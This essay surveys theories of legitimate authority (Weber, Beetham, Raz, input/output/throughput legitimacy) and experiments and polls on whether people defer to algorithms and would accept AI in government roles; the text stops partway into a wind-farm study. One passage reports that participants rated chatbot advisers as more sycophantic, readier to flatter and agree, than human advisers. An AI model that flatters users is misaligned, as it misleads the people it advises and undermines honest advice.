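# Could an AI system gain legitimate authority in human eyes?

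## What legitimate authority is and how it is measured

Legitimate authority is power that people obey because they believe its holder has a right to command. Sociologists, political scientists and philosophers have studied it mainly in states, armies, churches and firms, where humans give the orders. Software now fills some of the same roles. It rules on pitches in baseball, directs workers, advises patients and, in Albania, holds the title of minister. People may comply with such a system because they fear whoever runs it, because its reasoning convinces them, or from habit. Whether they could also come to believe it has a right to command them is a separate question.

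A robber, a roadside salesman and a traffic officer can each get a driver to stop. The robber coerces the driver with a gun, and the salesman persuades the driver with a tempting offer. The driver would not stop if the robber had no gun or the offer were dull. The officer has authority, so a raised hand works even on a driver who is late, sees no danger ahead and thinks the stop pointless. Real cases are mixed, since drivers may also fear fines or prison, and much of the difficulty in studying authority is finding out which motive is at work.

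Threats and good reasons support authority, but only while they stay in the background. *Computer says no* (Weggemans, 2025), a Leiden doctoral thesis on the authority of digital systems, illustrates this with Hannah Arendt's example of a father. He can lose his authority by beating his child, which makes him a tyrant, or by arguing with the child, which makes him an equal. Weggemans also uses an older distinction between being *in* authority, as a judge or an officer is, and being *an* authority, as a doctor or a scholar is. Most AI systems that people consult are at best in the doctor's position, because they hold no office. That position can still carry great weight. The Roman Senate had no formal right to issue enforceable commands, yet the popular assembly usually did what it urged. The historian Theodor Mommsen described the Senate's pronouncements as "more than advice and less than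 command".

### Weber's definitions and his three types

Most later work starts from the German sociologist Max Weber. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) defined power as the probability that someone can get his way despite resistance, whatever the means. He defined authority (*Herrschaft*) more narrowly, as the probability that a given group of people will obey a given command. Authority requires at least a minimum of voluntary submission, which excludes a robber's power over his victim. A person who obeys, in Weber's sense, acts because of the command itself, whatever he thinks of its content.

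Weber did not count influence gained through skill in discussion, or a monopoly's power to dictate terms, as authority. In his example, a big bank that can force other banks into a cartel has power over them, but it has authority only if its managers can give those banks orders and expect obedience to the orders as such, regardless of what they contain. Similarly, when a whole industry depends on an AI system, the system, or the company that owns it, has a great deal of power, but dependence alone does not amount to authority in Weber's sense.

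Weber thought that a stable system of authority usually depends on a belief in its legitimacy. Custom, affection, ideals and material advantage all help to hold a ruler's staff together, but he considered them unreliable even in combination, so every system of authority tries to cultivate the belief that it is rightful. In his lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, he granted that fear, hope and all sorts of interests also determine obedience in practice. He sorted authority into three pure types by the kind of belief that supports it, and warned that historically they rarely occur in pure form.

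Legal-rational authority rests on enacted rules. Followers believe that the rules are valid and that people who hold office under them may give orders. Regular procedure sustains this belief. Followers owe obedience to the impersonal system of rules, and to an official only within the limits of the office. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber listed the features of this type: a defined sphere of competence for each office, appointment by technical qualification, written records, a hierarchy with a right of appeal, and the same treatment for everyone in the same situation. Talcott Parsons (1947), in his introduction to the same book, noted the weakness that a population may find that the correct application of formal rules offends its sense of justice. Of the three types, this looks the easiest for a machine to fit, since impersonality is part of the ideal. But Weber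 tied bureaucratic authority to rules that the intellect can analyse, and a system that even its makers cannot explain fits that description badly.

Traditional authority rests on custom. Followers believe in the sanctity of an order that has always existed, and they are personally loyal to whoever holds a customary position in it. Precedent matters so much that a chief with a new rule has to present it as an old one that his wisdom has rediscovered. Custom also leaves him some discretion to grant favours as he pleases. If he oversteps the customary limits, he endangers his position, but followers resist him personally and the system survives. An AI system has no long past to appeal to, so it could draw on tradition only from inside an older institution, such as a court or a church.

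Charismatic authority rests on devotion to an individual whom followers regard as having superhuman or at least exceptional powers. They follow from enthusiasm, or from despair and hope, and they see recognizing the leader as a duty. Signs and successes sustain their devotion, and long failure ends it, above all failure to benefit the followers. In imperial China, Weber noted, drought or flood could force the emperor to do public penance or even abdicate, because people took these as signs that he lacked the required virtue. Weber wrote only about persons, but he treated followers' regard for the leader as decisive. He was willing to class Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, as charismatic while allowing that Smith might have been a sophisticated swindler. On that approach, whether an AI system had charisma would depend on how its followers regarded it and whether it kept proving itself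 to them, not on what it was really like inside.

### What later theory added

The best-known attack on this scheme is *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), in which the British political theorist David Beetham called Weber's influence on the study of legitimacy "an almost unqualified disaster". He argued that if legitimacy is only a belief, then rulers can manufacture it with good publicity, and the fall of the communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989 was a failure of public relations. Beetham held that power is legitimate when it can be justified by people's beliefs, whether or not anyone has considered the question. His example was the British electoral system, which he argued was losing legitimacy because its results diverged increasingly from the votes cast, in a society that believed in representation. Nobody's beliefs had changed, and the weakness existed before the public noticed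 it.

Beetham put three conditions in place of Weber's single belief:

- Power must follow established rules. A coup breaks this condition, and Beetham called the result illegitimacy.
- Beliefs that rulers and ruled share must justify the rules. They concern the proper source of authority, the qualities that fit someone to hold power, and the common interest that power should serve. Where they are missing or have shifted, as when people stop thinking that noble birth makes a better ruler, there is a legitimacy deficit.
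- The subordinate must show consent by some act that their society recognises, such as voting or swearing an oath. The act binds even a person who performs it out of self-interest. Mass disobedience withdraws consent, and this is delegitimation.

A parliament could meet the rule condition for an AI system by passing a single statute. The condition about shared beliefs is much harder to meet, because it depends on whether people think a machine can have the qualities that make someone fit to judge or govern.

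Beetham's criticism applies more strongly to surveys with a single blunt question about legitimacy than to Weber, who did say that attitudes must show up in matching conduct. Weber's concept is also still needed, because finding out whether people *could* come to regard an AI as a rightful authority requires finding out, at some stage, what they believe. Beetham widens the search to include the standards people already hold, which might favour an AI (if people value impartiality, for example) or exclude it.

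Political scientists who study the European Union instead divide legitimacy by the source of acceptance. The German scholar Fritz Scharpf separated input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' participation and representation, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems. Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2010) added throughput legitimacy, which concerns the governing process between input and output and is judged by its efficiency, accountability, transparency and openness to consultation. She linked these types to Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government of, by and for the people. Input is government by and of the people, output is government for them, and throughput is government *with* them.

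Scharpf thought the European Union had to rely on output legitimacy because Europeans lacked the shared identity that input legitimacy needs. An AI system is in a similar position, since nobody elects it and its advocates mostly promise results. A careful process might not make up for the lack of input. Schmidt (2019) argued in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* that throughput, the quality of the process, is indispensable but cannot replace input or output.

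An AI system could gain input legitimacy indirectly, through a chain of delegation. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) describes such a chain in German constitutional law. Voters elect a parliament, parliament installs a government, and officials who exercise public power must owe their posts to a decision that can be traced back through these steps to the voters. Private bodies may sometimes exercise delegated power, but this exception must be justified, for instance by their superior expertise. If citizens accepted an AI's rulings because a ministry had appointed it, the AI would have what can be called borrowed legitimacy, meaning that people accept it because a trusted institution stands behind it.

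The American psychologist Tom Tyler uses the term procedural justice for people's judgement that an authority reached its decision fairly. He argues that they judge this by asking whether they got a hearing, whether the decision-maker was neutral and whether it treated them with respect. Engel credits this research with showing that people's compliance with legal rules depends above all on how they feel officials and courts have treated them or someone close to them. Procedural justice overlaps with throughput, but Schmidt's criteria describe how institutions work, while Tyler's describe what a person experiences. An automated benefits office might therefore score well on efficiency and transparency while a claimant feels that no one listened.

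### Perceived and normative legitimacy

The discussion so far has concerned perceived legitimacy, which is whether people believe an authority has the right to rule. Normative legitimacy is whether its claim to that right is justified. Engel finds both in the biblical instruction to give Caesar what is Caesar's. The verse states a duty to obey, but it assumes that Caesar is not a robber. If he is, the duty no longer holds. Germany's Basic Law explicitly grants a right to resist illegitimate government.

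Philosophers have proposed many grounds for a right to rule, including actual consent (John Locke), hypothetical consent (John Rawls) and fair reciprocity (H. L. A. Hart). The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's proposal in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) bears most directly on AI. Raz thought that authority exists to serve the people under it. Each person already has reasons that apply to her, such as reasons to stay healthy or to avoid a collision. Someone normally has authority over her if she would act on those reasons better by treating that person's directives as binding than by working things out for herself. The directive then replaces her own weighing of the reasons it covers, rather than adding one more reason to weigh. Such authority is limited to particular people and subjects, so a pharmacist may have it over a patient about drug doses and over nobody about tax. Raz later added that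 getting the matter right must be more important than deciding for oneself, a condition that the choice of a spouse would presumably fail.

Raz's test does not require an authority to be human or popular. If a program sets insulin doses more safely than a diabetic patient can, then on Raz's account the patient has good reason to treat its instructions as binding, even if he thinks it has no right to give them. The program would pass the test without being perceived as legitimate. An authority can also be perceived as legitimate and fail the test. Weggemans describes a charlatan doctor whose authority is real in its effects for as long as patients trust that he could give good reasons for his advice. Similarly, devoted followers of a chatbot with bad judgement would feel bound by instructions that served them worse than their own thinking.

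Some philosophers reject Raz's test as an account of the right to command. Stephen Darwall has objected that being a reliable guide to someone's reasons gives a person no standing to demand obedience. A client who ignores an excellent financial adviser is foolish but has not wronged the adviser. If Darwall is right, accuracy alone could not give an AI normative authority. Accuracy might still lead people to see an AI as having authority, and experiments and surveys can test whether it does.

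### How researchers measure it

Attitude scales are the most common instrument. Respondents say how far they agree with statements about a decision-maker. The statements closest to the concept of legitimate authority are about a right to decide or a duty to obey, for example that a court has the right to decide such cases, or that people should obey the law even when they think it wrong. Agreement with the second kind shows a felt duty to obey, the sense that one should comply without a sanction and without being convinced. Scales are cheap and let researchers compare a human official with a machine on the same items. But agreeing with a statement has no consequences for the respondent, and few respondents have ever had to obey an AI. Beetham objected to the whole approach, arguing that the evidence of legitimacy is public and lies in laws, shared values and acts of consent, not in whether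 people say they believe a power is legitimate. GSDRC's *Alternative understandings of legitimacy*, a guide for development agencies, concludes more moderately that if consent is part of legitimacy, researchers have to look at perceptions and actions together.

A harder test of legitimacy is whether people accept a decision that goes against them. Winners have reason to be content with whoever decided, so their approval is weak evidence of legitimacy. Political scientists call it losers' consent when the defeated side in an election accepts the result, and the idea also applies to a failed loan application or a lost lawsuit. In a typical experiment, everyone reads about the same unfavourable outcome, and the experimenter varies at random whether a person or an algorithm decided it. Any difference in acceptance must then come from who made the decision. But Weber observed that people may submit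 out of weakness and helplessness, because they see no acceptable alternative, so someone who accepts an algorithm's refusal may be resigned to it without thinking it rightful. Asking whether she would appeal, or would let the same decision-maker handle her next case, helps to distinguish resignation from a belief that the decision was rightful.

Researchers can also watch what people do. Engel and his colleagues ran a laboratory experiment in which participants earned money at a tedious task and were supposed to pay 30 per cent of it in tax. The tax was donated to one of ten organisations, chosen so that most participants would like some and dislike others. By default a random draw picked the recipient, but participants could pay to switch to a regime that gave them a vote, and the regimes differed in how much weight each vote carried. The more influence a regime offered, the more people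 paid to enter it and the more honestly they paid their tax. Engel concludes that they bought a say mainly to get the result they wanted, because most believed, correctly, that others would choose organisations they themselves found acceptable. The experimenters knew this because they had asked participants which recipients they expected to be popular. Without that question, the team could have taken the results as strong support for input legitimacy, mistaking a preference about outcomes for a belief about rightful procedure.

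Compliance is ambiguous for the same reason. Beetham stressed that people may obey on moral grounds, prudential grounds or both, and a system that holds on to power by force can look stable for decades. He cites Eastern Europe, where communist rule fell quickly once Mikhail Gorbachev made clear that Soviet troops would no longer intervene. Obedience is therefore the best evidence of legitimacy when sanctions are weak, nobody is watching and the person disagrees with the order. Few studies of AI meet all these conditions, partly because almost every AI system that issues orders has an institution behind it that can punish disobedience.

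Surveys about AI more often ask about trust, which is weaker than legitimacy. Engel writes that perceived legitimacy is essentially a matter of trust, but he means trust that rulers exercise their powers rightfully. Survey questions about trust in AI usually measure whether people think the system is reliable. Someone can think so without believing that the system has a right to decide or that they have a duty to comply. For example, a driver may trust a navigation app more than any traffic officer and still consider himself free to ignore its next instruction. It is just as common for people to accept an authority they don't trust. A litigant may distrust a judge, expect a mistake, and still think herself bound by the ruling until a higher court overturns it.

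## Laboratory studies of when people follow an algorithm's advice

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies of forecasting, on matters such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that statistical rules predicted better than people did. Clinical psychologists met his findings with hostility. In 2000 a meta-analysis pooled 136 comparisons from earlier studies in health and behaviour and found that formulas were, on average, 10 per cent more accurate. Many people still preferred a human forecaster. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named this preference and tested one explanation for it. The paper defines an algorithm as any evidence-based formula or rule, so its results concern simple statistical models rather than present-day AI. They are still relevant to authority, because accuracy is the main thing a machine adviser has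 to offer.

### People drop a model once they see it err

In the first of their five experiments, 361 people in a university laboratory played business school admissions officers. They read eight facts about each of several real past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how the applicant had ranked among classmates. The researchers had built a statistical model from the same kind of data, and told participants that thoughtful analysts had developed it.

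The researchers then split the participants at random into four groups of about 90. One group watched the model forecast 15 applicants and learned each applicant's true result. Another made its own 15 forecasts and got the same feedback. A third group made forecasts and saw the model's beside them, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then moved on to ten more applicants, earning a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result. Before starting, they chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or the model's.

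The model's forecasts correlated with real outcomes at 0.53, against 0.16 for the participants' own, and betting on the model would have earned them an average of $1.78 instead of $1.38. But people who had seen its forecasts were much less likely to bet on it than people who had not. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 in the group that had watched only the model. Participants who had watched themselves make larger errors lost little confidence in their own forecasts, averaging 2.47 against 2.70 in the control group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

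Four more experiments brought the total to 2,367 participants and gave similar results. Two used a different task, ranking American states by their number of departing airline passengers, in which people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. In another, participants chose between the model and an earlier participant's forecasts, so attachment to their own opinions could not explain the choice. Across the five experiments, 83 per cent of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet they were among the people least likely to bet on it. In the first airline experiment, the effect fell short of statistical significance among people who had seen the model do better. The researchers, who had also found weaker results in some earlier studies, repeated the experiment with 1,036 people, and this time the effect was clear.

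Part of the explanation is that people expected too much of the model. In the larger airline experiment, participants who had seen no forecasts thought the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only six. They also expected to get about 17 right themselves, when people actually got about two, yet seeing the results lowered confidence in the model more than confidence in people. Participants rated people better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, so they may have treated a human error as a lapse and the model's error as a permanent fault. High expectations do not explain everything, though. Even among participants who thought the model more likely than themselves to be exactly right, 55 per cent of those who had watched it perform bet on it, compared with 63 per cent of those who had not.

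Weber's charismatic leader also loses followers by failing, but only after failing for a long time. Ten or 15 forecasts were enough to reduce people's trust in the model, even though it was doing better than the alternative.

### The same advice under two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reached what looked like the opposite conclusion. Instead of asking people to choose a forecaster, they measured how far advice moved people's answers. A participant gives an estimate, receives advice and then gives a final estimate. The weight on advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the participant covers:

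weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses that a man weighs 160 pounds, hears an estimate of 180 and settles on 169, she has moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, so her "weight on advice" is 0.45. It would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it outright. In earlier research, people typically gave another person's advice a weight of 0.30 to 0.35, although they would generally have been more accurate if they had averaged the two guesses, which is a weight of 0.5.

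This measure lets researchers keep the advice identical and change only its label. In the first experiment, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph. Everyone then received an estimate of 163 pounds, the average guess of 415 earlier participants and one pound below his actual weight. Some participants read that it was the average estimate of people in a past experiment, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. Both descriptions were true, because averaging is a simple algorithm. Logg and colleagues then tried the same comparison with less factual questions.

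| What participants estimated | Participants | Weight on advice, human label | Weight on advice, algorithm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight, from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| This week's chart positions of ten songs | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How much someone would like a possible date | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| A man's weight again, with university students and one human adviser | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

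Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the dating experiment. On average, the researchers expected participants to give human advice more weight, by 0.14, but participants gave more weight to the advice labelled as an algorithm's, by 0.11. Most participants also chose algorithms when they could compare the options directly. Three quarters of those given a choice of advice on the photograph chose an algorithm's over another participant's. When a bonus depended on the accuracy of one forecast, 88 per cent picked an algorithm's forecast over another participant's, and 66 per cent picked it over their own.

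Logg and colleagues called this effect algorithm appreciation, but people still gave the algorithm's advice less weight than it deserved. The researchers told 671 people that their advice came either from one random person or from an algorithm that used the estimates of 314 people. Statistically, participants should have moved their own estimates halfway towards the single person's and all the way to the algorithm's. On average, they moved 24% of the way towards the person's estimate and 34% of the way towards the algorithm's, so they fell further short with the algorithm even though they gave it more weight.

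### Why the results differ

The two sets of experiments are more compatible than their titles suggest. Logg's participants never learned how accurate the algorithm was. Dietvorst's participants also preferred the model, or were indifferent, when they had seen no forecasts, and Logg and colleagues found a clear preference for the model when they reused the airline task without feedback. People therefore seem to start with a high opinion of algorithms and lower it when they see mistakes. But in a 1999 experiment that Logg and colleagues cite, people still preferred a computer system's answers after seeing it err. In many fields, nobody gets this kind of feedback. An employer never finds out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job, so a hiring algorithm could keep its reputation for years even if it didn't deserve it.

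Confidence in one's own judgement also matters, and it is strongest among experts. Logg and colleagues recruited 70 national security professionals, most of them American government employees or contractors, and 301 people from an online marketplace for paid tasks. Both groups estimated the weight of the man in the photograph and the chances of three events, such as Britain triggering its exit from the European Union by a certain date. The online workers gave more weight to advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, so their forecasts were less accurate than those of online workers who had the algorithm's advice. If other professions behave the same way, judges, doctors and others who would have to work alongside an official AI may be among the slowest to defer to it.

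The kind of question also matters. Logg and colleagues reviewed studies in which people relied on friends rather than recommendation software for books, films and jokes, and in which people imagining themselves as patients were more likely to accept an operation if a doctor, rather than a computer, recommended it. Their own dating experiment does not fit a simple split between matters of fact and matters of taste, but its participants were predicting a stranger's taste, which is closer to forecasting than to choosing for themselves.

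People seem reluctant to let machines make moral decisions, as Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018). In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence* (2019), Chiara Longoni and colleagues attributed patients' reluctance to a belief that a machine will neglect what is unique about them. Exploratory ratings collected by Dietvorst and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. Their participants thought people were better than the model at treating each business student individually, but not at treating each state individually.

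Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation*, a commentary on Logg's paper, reports another suggestion, that people accept algorithms when deciding for others and resist them when deciding for themselves. This may help explain the medical results. It cannot explain why Dietvorst and Logg disagreed, because the tasks in both studies were equally remote from the participants' own lives. Dietvorst's tasks concerned business school applicants and airline passengers, and Logg's concerned song charts.

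People are also more willing to use a flawed algorithm if they have some control over it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, ran three experiments in which participants could earn money by using either their own forecasts or those of an algorithm built by experts. Participants were willing to use the imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Since a slight adjustment was enough, having a say probably mattered to them at least as much as correcting errors. This is useful to designers who want people to use such tools, but less encouraging for an AI's prospects as an authority, because participants accepted the algorithm on condition that they could overrule it a little.

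### What the pooled studies show

By the mid-2020s, researchers had enough of these experiments to test the competing explanations against one another. In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin, Lu and colleagues (2025) pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI to a human only if they think both that AI is more capable than humans at the task and that the task does not call for personal treatment. To test this, they had raters score 93 kinds of decision on both points.

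The team measured preferences in Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. People preferred AI by 0.27 where both conditions held and preferred humans by 0.50 in all other cases. They tended to favour AI for predicting a product's sales or estimating the period of a painting, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where Jackson Lu teaches. They were warier of it in therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. In MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), Lu attributes this to people wanting a recruiter or doctor who can see them as distinct from other people. The reluctance persists even when AI is more accurate. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives the example of patients who prefer a human doctor to an AI system that is better at identifying skin cancer from images.

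Qin and colleagues also sorted the studies into four groups, splitting them at the median ratings of how capable AI seemed and how personal the task was. The average across the groups, weighted by number of samples, is about −0.26, a modest preference for humans. Only the group in which AI seemed capable and the task was impersonal leaned towards AI, at 0.20. When AI seemed capable but the task was personal, the average was −0.36. Resistance was strongest, at −0.70, for impersonal tasks at which people thought AI less capable, so an impersonal task does not by itself lead people to prefer AI. The team also tested ratings of how far a task involved logic or emotion, but no combination that included either rating predicted a preference for AI.

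The framework summarizes averages well but is a weak guide to any particular case. Even for tasks that met both conditions, the team would expect four out of five new results to fall between −0.26 and 0.66, so some studies of apparently ideal tasks will find that people prefer a human. Another doubt is that the raters' judgments of what people think AI is good at may partly reflect the same attitudes that the participants showed. The most serious limitation is that the newest article in the collection dates from 2022, before chatbots such as ChatGPT came into general use, and perceptions of what AI can do may have changed since. Perceptions of which decisions are personal may change more slowly.

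A second meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), suggests that aversion was already fading. It covers two decades of consumers' reactions to AI, with 440 results from 76,142 people. The average result was −0.21, close to the figure that Qin's groups imply, though the result of a new study could plausibly fall anywhere between −1.20 and 0.78. Responses became less negative over time, most of all in judgements of performance and competence, and aversion was near zero in the most recent years. It was also smaller in more realistic studies. Some of the classic aversion may therefore have come from describing an unfamiliar machine to people in an artificial setting.

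### Language models as advisers

Older experiments used statistical models that produced a number, while newer ones use language models, which can explain their advice, answer objections and respond to the details a user gives. This might satisfy the wish for personal treatment that made people less willing to follow earlier systems' advice. The results so far suggest that it does, at least in how people rate the advice.

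*When AI Gives Advice* (2025) is the clearest example. In its two studies, which had 210 participants in all, experts compared advice from language models with the most popular Reddit replies to people who had asked for help with everyday well-being. The experts ranked the models' advice higher overall and for effectiveness, warmth and their willingness to seek such advice again. The framework of Qin and colleagues predicts that people would prefer a human for personal problems like these. But the pieces of advice differed in content, so the studies could not isolate the effect of an AI label the way Logg's experiments did. Top-voted comments from strangers are also a lower standard than advice from a friend or a counsellor. The second study found that light polishing could make human advice competitive with the AI's, which suggests that some of the models' advantage was in the writing.

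People do not necessarily act on advice that they rate highly. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants make a donation decision with real consequences after discussing it with a chatbot, discussing it with another person, or receiving no advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. In the conversation logs, the chatbots shared more facts and more often stated an opinion and gave reasons for their recommendations. Yet donations did not differ between the groups. Human advice had no effect either, so the result does not suggest that people resist machines in particular, but the high ratings are not evidence that the chatbots had special influence over people's decisions.

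The older pattern therefore holds in part. General distrust of machine advice has weakened, and in these two experiments people rated language models above human advisers on matters that were supposed to favour humans. Qin and colleagues had already found a similar gap between opinion and behaviour, with appreciation of AI stronger in studies of attitudes than in studies of behaviour. Maier's experiment does not test Dietvorst's finding about visible errors. A donation has no correct answer, so participants could not catch the chatbot making the kind of plain mistake that undermined confidence in the admissions model.

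Participants in that experiment also rated the chatbots as more sycophantic than the human advisers, meaning readier to flatter and agree, but more trustworthy. This complicates any claim that people defer to chatbots, because a person who follows an adviser that agrees with her has not deferred to it. In Logg's formula, the weight on advice is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the distance between them is zero. Evidence of deference has to come from cases in which the adviser disagrees.

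### Advice and the right to command

Even strong deference in these experiments would concern a question of fact or good judgement. The person who moves her guess from 160 to 169 pounds treats the advice as evidence. She does not think she is obliged to follow it, and nobody could complain if she stayed at 160. In Weggemans's terms, the algorithm is at most *an* authority for her, not *in* authority.

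Someone who treated an algorithm's estimate as binding in Raz's sense would give it a weight of 1, however sure she had been of her first guess. Average weights between 0.2 and 0.5 suggest that most participants counted the advice as one consideration among others, although an average can hide a few people who adopted it outright. Even a weight of 1 would not establish that the algorithm had authority over someone, because she may simply have been convinced that its estimate was better, and that is not obedience in Weber's sense.

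Participants in Dietvorst's forecasting experiments could also reject the model after a few bad forecasts. People under an authority lack that freedom; a litigant, for example, cannot replace her judge after a ruling she thinks mistaken. The advice imposed no loss on anyone either, so none of these experiments tested losers' consent. Evidence on that has to come from studies in which the machine makes decisions, such as those on AI in government, or gives orders.

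The advice experiments show how fragile a reputation for accuracy can be. Dietvorst's participants turned away from a model that made smaller errors than they did. An authority that people obeyed only because it was usually right would have the same weakness. Courts and parliaments often make visible mistakes but keep much of their standing, because people's acceptance of them does not depend on each decision being correct.

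## Polls and experiments on AI in place of politicians and officials

Politicians and officials make decisions that bind even people who disagree, so asking whether AI should do their work bears more directly on legitimate authority than the advice experiments did. Some polls seem very favourable to AI. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that surveys people around the world in its Global Dialogues, reported that 58 per cent of respondents trusted chatbots more than their elected representatives and 38 per cent expected AI to make better decisions than their government. Other polls suggest the opposite. In September 2026, about eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, that the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control.

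### What the poll questions measure

The same person could give all three answers. Whether people trust a chatbot more than a politician depends as much on the politician's reputation as on the chatbot's, and someone who trusts neither can still put the chatbot ahead. The two also do different jobs, since a chatbot answers a person's questions and a representative votes on her taxes. Expecting better decisions from AI is closer to output legitimacy, because it concerns results, and the share who expected this was 20 points lower. Even someone who expects AI to decide better may deny that it has any right to decide.

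Support is lower when pollsters ask about handing over power to AI. In 2019 the Center for the Governance of Change, a research centre at IE University in Spain, found that 25 per cent of Europeans were somewhat or totally in favour of letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. Support ranged from 43 per cent in the Netherlands to 19 per cent in Portugal. In *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, Starke and Lünich (2020) took the 25 per cent as a sign that demand for AI in politics would grow. In *With AI through the energy crisis?*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) reported that about 15 per cent of respondents to a representative survey in Germany in 2023 favoured using AI in political decisions.

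*Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) reports a November 2024 survey of YouGov's online panel in Britain and Rakuten Insight's in Japan, with complete answers from 987 British and 2,157 Japanese respondents. They rated how far they would support AI performing "simple routine tasks" in public administration over the next few years, and then "complex tasks", on a scale from 1 (no support at all) to 5 (complete support). British respondents averaged 2.72 for simple tasks and 2.23 for complex ones. Japanese respondents averaged 3.08 and 2.75, so only simple tasks in Japan scored above the middle of the scale. People recruited online may be more comfortable with technology than the general public, in which case these figures would overstate public support.

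Pickering and colleagues found that people in Britain and Japan who trusted their government more also tended to support AI more, the opposite of what would be expected if disappointment with politicians made people want AI. Trust in government was low in both countries, at 2.84 out of 7 in Britain and 3.35 in Japan. After the researchers controlled for age, sex, education, political views and other traits, each extra point of trust went with 0.13 points more support for AI in simple tasks in Britain, and 0.08 in Japan. A Briton at the top of the trust scale would therefore score about 0.8 points higher than one at the bottom. The link weakened when the researchers also controlled for attitudes to AI, and for complex tasks in Britain it was no longer statistically significant. The strongest predictor of support was the belief that AI has many beneficial applications.

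A survey taken at one time cannot establish causation, but the pattern makes it harder to read the 58 per cent figure as a wish to replace politicians with machines. The wording of the questions may explain the difference. Pickering and colleagues asked about government-run AI in public administration, and a person who distrusts ministers has little reason to want them to have a powerful new tool, but might still prefer an imaginary AI that is independent of them. Any real system needs someone to choose it, set its goals and give it a position, as Albania's government did with its virtual minister. People's view of an AI in government may therefore depend largely on what they think of those who put it there, in which case its legitimacy is borrowed from them.

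### An EU budget by politicians, by AI or by both

Polls usually leave respondents to imagine what AI in government would look like. Starke and Lünich described it to them. In April 2019 they invited 3,000 members of a German panel of unpaid volunteers to take part in an online experiment, and 572 completed it and passed the quality checks. Everyone read about 250 words on how the European Union sets its annual budget and saw the same pie chart of the spending. The researchers varied only the account of who decided:

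- **Politicians.** The European Commission drafts the budget. The governments of the member states and the elected European Parliament then debate it, change it if necessary and pass it.
- **AI alone.** Computers at the European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's finances, gather all the data available at EU level, and an AI calculates the "optimal" distribution within a few hours. The court audits the result, and the Commission's president and budget commissioner sign it.
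- **Both.** The AI calculates a budget in the same way, but the political institutions then debate it, negotiate over it and change it if necessary.

Respondents then rated the arrangement on scales from 1 to 5. To measure input legitimacy, the researchers asked whether citizens could take part in the process and whether "people like me" could influence it. For throughput legitimacy, they asked whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate. For output legitimacy, they asked whether the process would achieve the budget's goals, such as protecting the environment, and separately whether respondents accepted, agreed with and were satisfied with the decision.

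| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Politicians | AI alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input: citizens have a say | 1.90 | 1.45 | 1.66 |
| Throughput: the process is fair and appropriate | 2.92 | 2.55 | 2.84 |
| Output: it will achieve its goals | 3.37 | 3.18 | 3.31 |
| Output: I accept the decision | 3.15 | 2.67 | 3.12 |

AI alone scored lower than politicians on all four measures, and the differences were statistically significant. The combined arrangement scored lower than politicians on input legitimacy, but there was no statistically significant difference on the other three measures. Respondents knew that the combined process relied heavily on a machine, rating it 4.16 out of 5 for automation, close to the 4.52 for AI alone. They still accepted its decision as readily as the politicians'.

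The researchers had expected AI to do better than politicians on output legitimacy, since people often think of algorithms as objective and accurate. The experiment's text also encouraged this view by calling the AI's budget optimal. But respondents thought the same budget was less likely to achieve its goals when an AI had drawn it up. This weakens the idea that good results could make up for an AI's lack of input legitimacy. In most areas of policy, citizens cannot easily check the results, so their opinion of a decision partly reflects their opinion of whoever made it.

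All the procedures in the experiment scored low on input legitimacy. Even the politicians' procedure, which includes an elected parliament, scored 1.90 out of 5. Respondents evidently felt that they had little say in the EU budget, and they thought AI would give them less. Starke and Lünich suggest that people see AI systems as more technocratic and remote from voters than EU politicians already are.

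In the arrangement with AI alone, humans still audited and signed the budget, but Parliament and the national governments had no part in it. Respondents may therefore have objected mainly to the loss of debate among elected politicians rather than to AI. A fourth group, reading about a budget that human experts had drawn up and the Commission had signed, would have helped to separate dislike of machines from dislike of rule by experts. The sample was also unusual, since nearly 60 per cent of respondents had a university-level education and they had volunteered because surveys interested them. The experiment took place more than three years before ChatGPT, when few people had talked to a capable AI.

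### Wind farms and a citizens' council

Lünich and colleagues tested the combined arrangement again with a larger German sample and a more local decision, where to build wind turbines. Germany intends to set aside 2 per cent of its land for wind power by 2032. Most Germans support the expansion in principle, but lawsuits and local opposition often delay it. In July and August 2022 the researchers recruited 1,205 people from a commercial panel, matched to the population by age, sex and education.

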